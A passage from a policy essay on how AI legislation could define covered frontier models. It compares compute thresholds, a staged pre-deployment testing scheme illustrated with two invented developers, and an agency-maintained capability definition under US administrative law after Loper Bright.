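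Anthropic's proposal combines "and" and "or" tests by requiring a compute condition and either of two financial conditions. The EU's rules are an "or" test, because the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold.

### Testing in stages

Legislators can apply the conditions at different times and attach different duties to each. Heim and Koessler's idea of compute as a first filter leads to a staged design, in which a quantity known before training determines which developers must test their models, and their further duties depend on the results.

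The first stage could cover any developer that plans a training run above 10^25 FLOP or research spending above $1 billion a year. It would have to notify the regulator, protect the training run from theft and agree on a schedule of tests. At the second stage, the developer and an outside body would test the model before the developer relied on it internally and again before release. The third stage would depend on the results. If they ruled out dangerous abilities, the developer would only have to keep a record of the tests and test again after a major change. If they did not, the developer would have to restrict access and secure the weights until it had better evidence.

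Two of the invented developers from earlier show how this would work. Birch, the start-up, has a cheap model that can help with a serious cyberattack and plans to publish the weights. Cedar, the retailer, has a large model well behind the frontier.

| Stage | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A planned run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP brings it into the scheme | A planned run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP brings it into the scheme |
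| Testing | The model carries out a serious attack | The model shows no dangerous ability |
| Duties after the results | It must secure the weights and may not publish them while the danger remains | It may release the model, with new tests after a major change |

Cedar pays for a round of tests but avoids the yearly reviews and risk summaries that SB 53 would require of it. Birch has to test before it publishes anything, which matters because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Each developer's duties fit the risks of its model, even though Cedar's model took more than seven times as much compute as Birch's.

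The result for Birch depends on the first threshold. At 10^26 operations, the American figure, Birch would never have to take the tests and would publish its model. At 10^25 it is covered for now, but if efficiency triples every year, training an equally capable model will take less than 10^25 operations within eight months, and about 3.8 × 10^24 after 18 months. Staging makes a low first threshold less burdensome, because the developer of a harmless model is soon released from the rules, but somebody still has to keep lowering the threshold.

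A staged law therefore needs a second way to trigger testing. The regulator could have the power to order tests of any model after a serious incident, a warning from researchers or a surprisingly high benchmark score. The EU's scientific panel can already alert the Commission to such models. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted by Biometric Update, has argued that testing before deployment is not enough and that governments should also collect reports of harm and learn from them. A late discovery is still useful when a company offers the model only through its own service, because the company can restrict access. If the weights have been published, the discovery mainly helps defenders prepare and lets the regulator test the developer's next model in time.

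The rules for leaving the scheme need as much care, since a failed attack in a test is weak evidence that a model is safe. A staged law could leave the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU does, and let old test results expire. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar expiry for audits, in which each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they changed.

The FRONTIER Act already contains part of this design. A large developer must choose risk thresholds, assess whether each of its frontier models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and use the results in deciding whether to deploy the model or use it internally. But good results do not release the developer from its other duties, so Cedar would still need a public framework and a yearly audit. The Act also would not require an assessment of a model below 10^26 operations, even one built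 by a large developer.

### A capability definition kept by an agency

The Center for Data Innovation wants coverage to depend on capability from the start. In August 2026 it called on Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already evaluates models, to develop a "dynamic definition" with the private sector. The definition would be based on the capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address, and the federal body would update it regularly. A single national definition would also keep state and federal rules from diverging further.

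The proposal would fix the main weakness of counting compute, but its two aims may conflict. The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to reflect dangerous capabilities and to cover only a "relatively small number" of models. If dangerous capabilities spread to 200 models, the agency would have to either cover them all or redefine danger to keep the number down.

Companies are more immediately concerned with whether they could predict the outcome. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that relying fully on benchmarks would leave too little legal certainty, because models quickly saturate benchmarks, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and no standard approach exists. It accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now, partly because providers must track it anyway to report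 energy use, and calls for an optional capability test alongside it. A staged law partly meets this objection, because the developer knows from its compute or budget that it will have to test, and only the consequences remain uncertain.

The other objection is that an agency that defines dangerous capability also decides which companies face the strictest rules, and American courts have become less willing to leave such decisions to agencies. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In 2011, for example, a court let the Department of Energy count motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors", although manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be called small. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

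*Legal Considerations* concludes that Congress can still delegate the definition if it does so explicitly, but that the wording is hard to get right. An agency that could change only a compute figure might be unable to respond to a breakthrough that made compute irrelevant. One that could define "frontier model" however it liked would be less accountable, and a court might strike down the power as too broad. If Congress had enacted something like the May 2024 version of SB 1047, an agency without explicit authority would have invited a lawsuit by publishing each year the amount of compute equivalent to the 2024 standard.

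The most defensible arrangement is probably for Congress to name the harms and the kinds of ability that matter, and for the agency to choose the tests and passing scores after public comment. Developers would also need time to adjust. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay for new thresholds is longer than a typical training run, so a company already training a model could usually finish before a new rule applied. For a newly discovered danger, that delay would be too long, because the best open-weight models could catch up before it ended.
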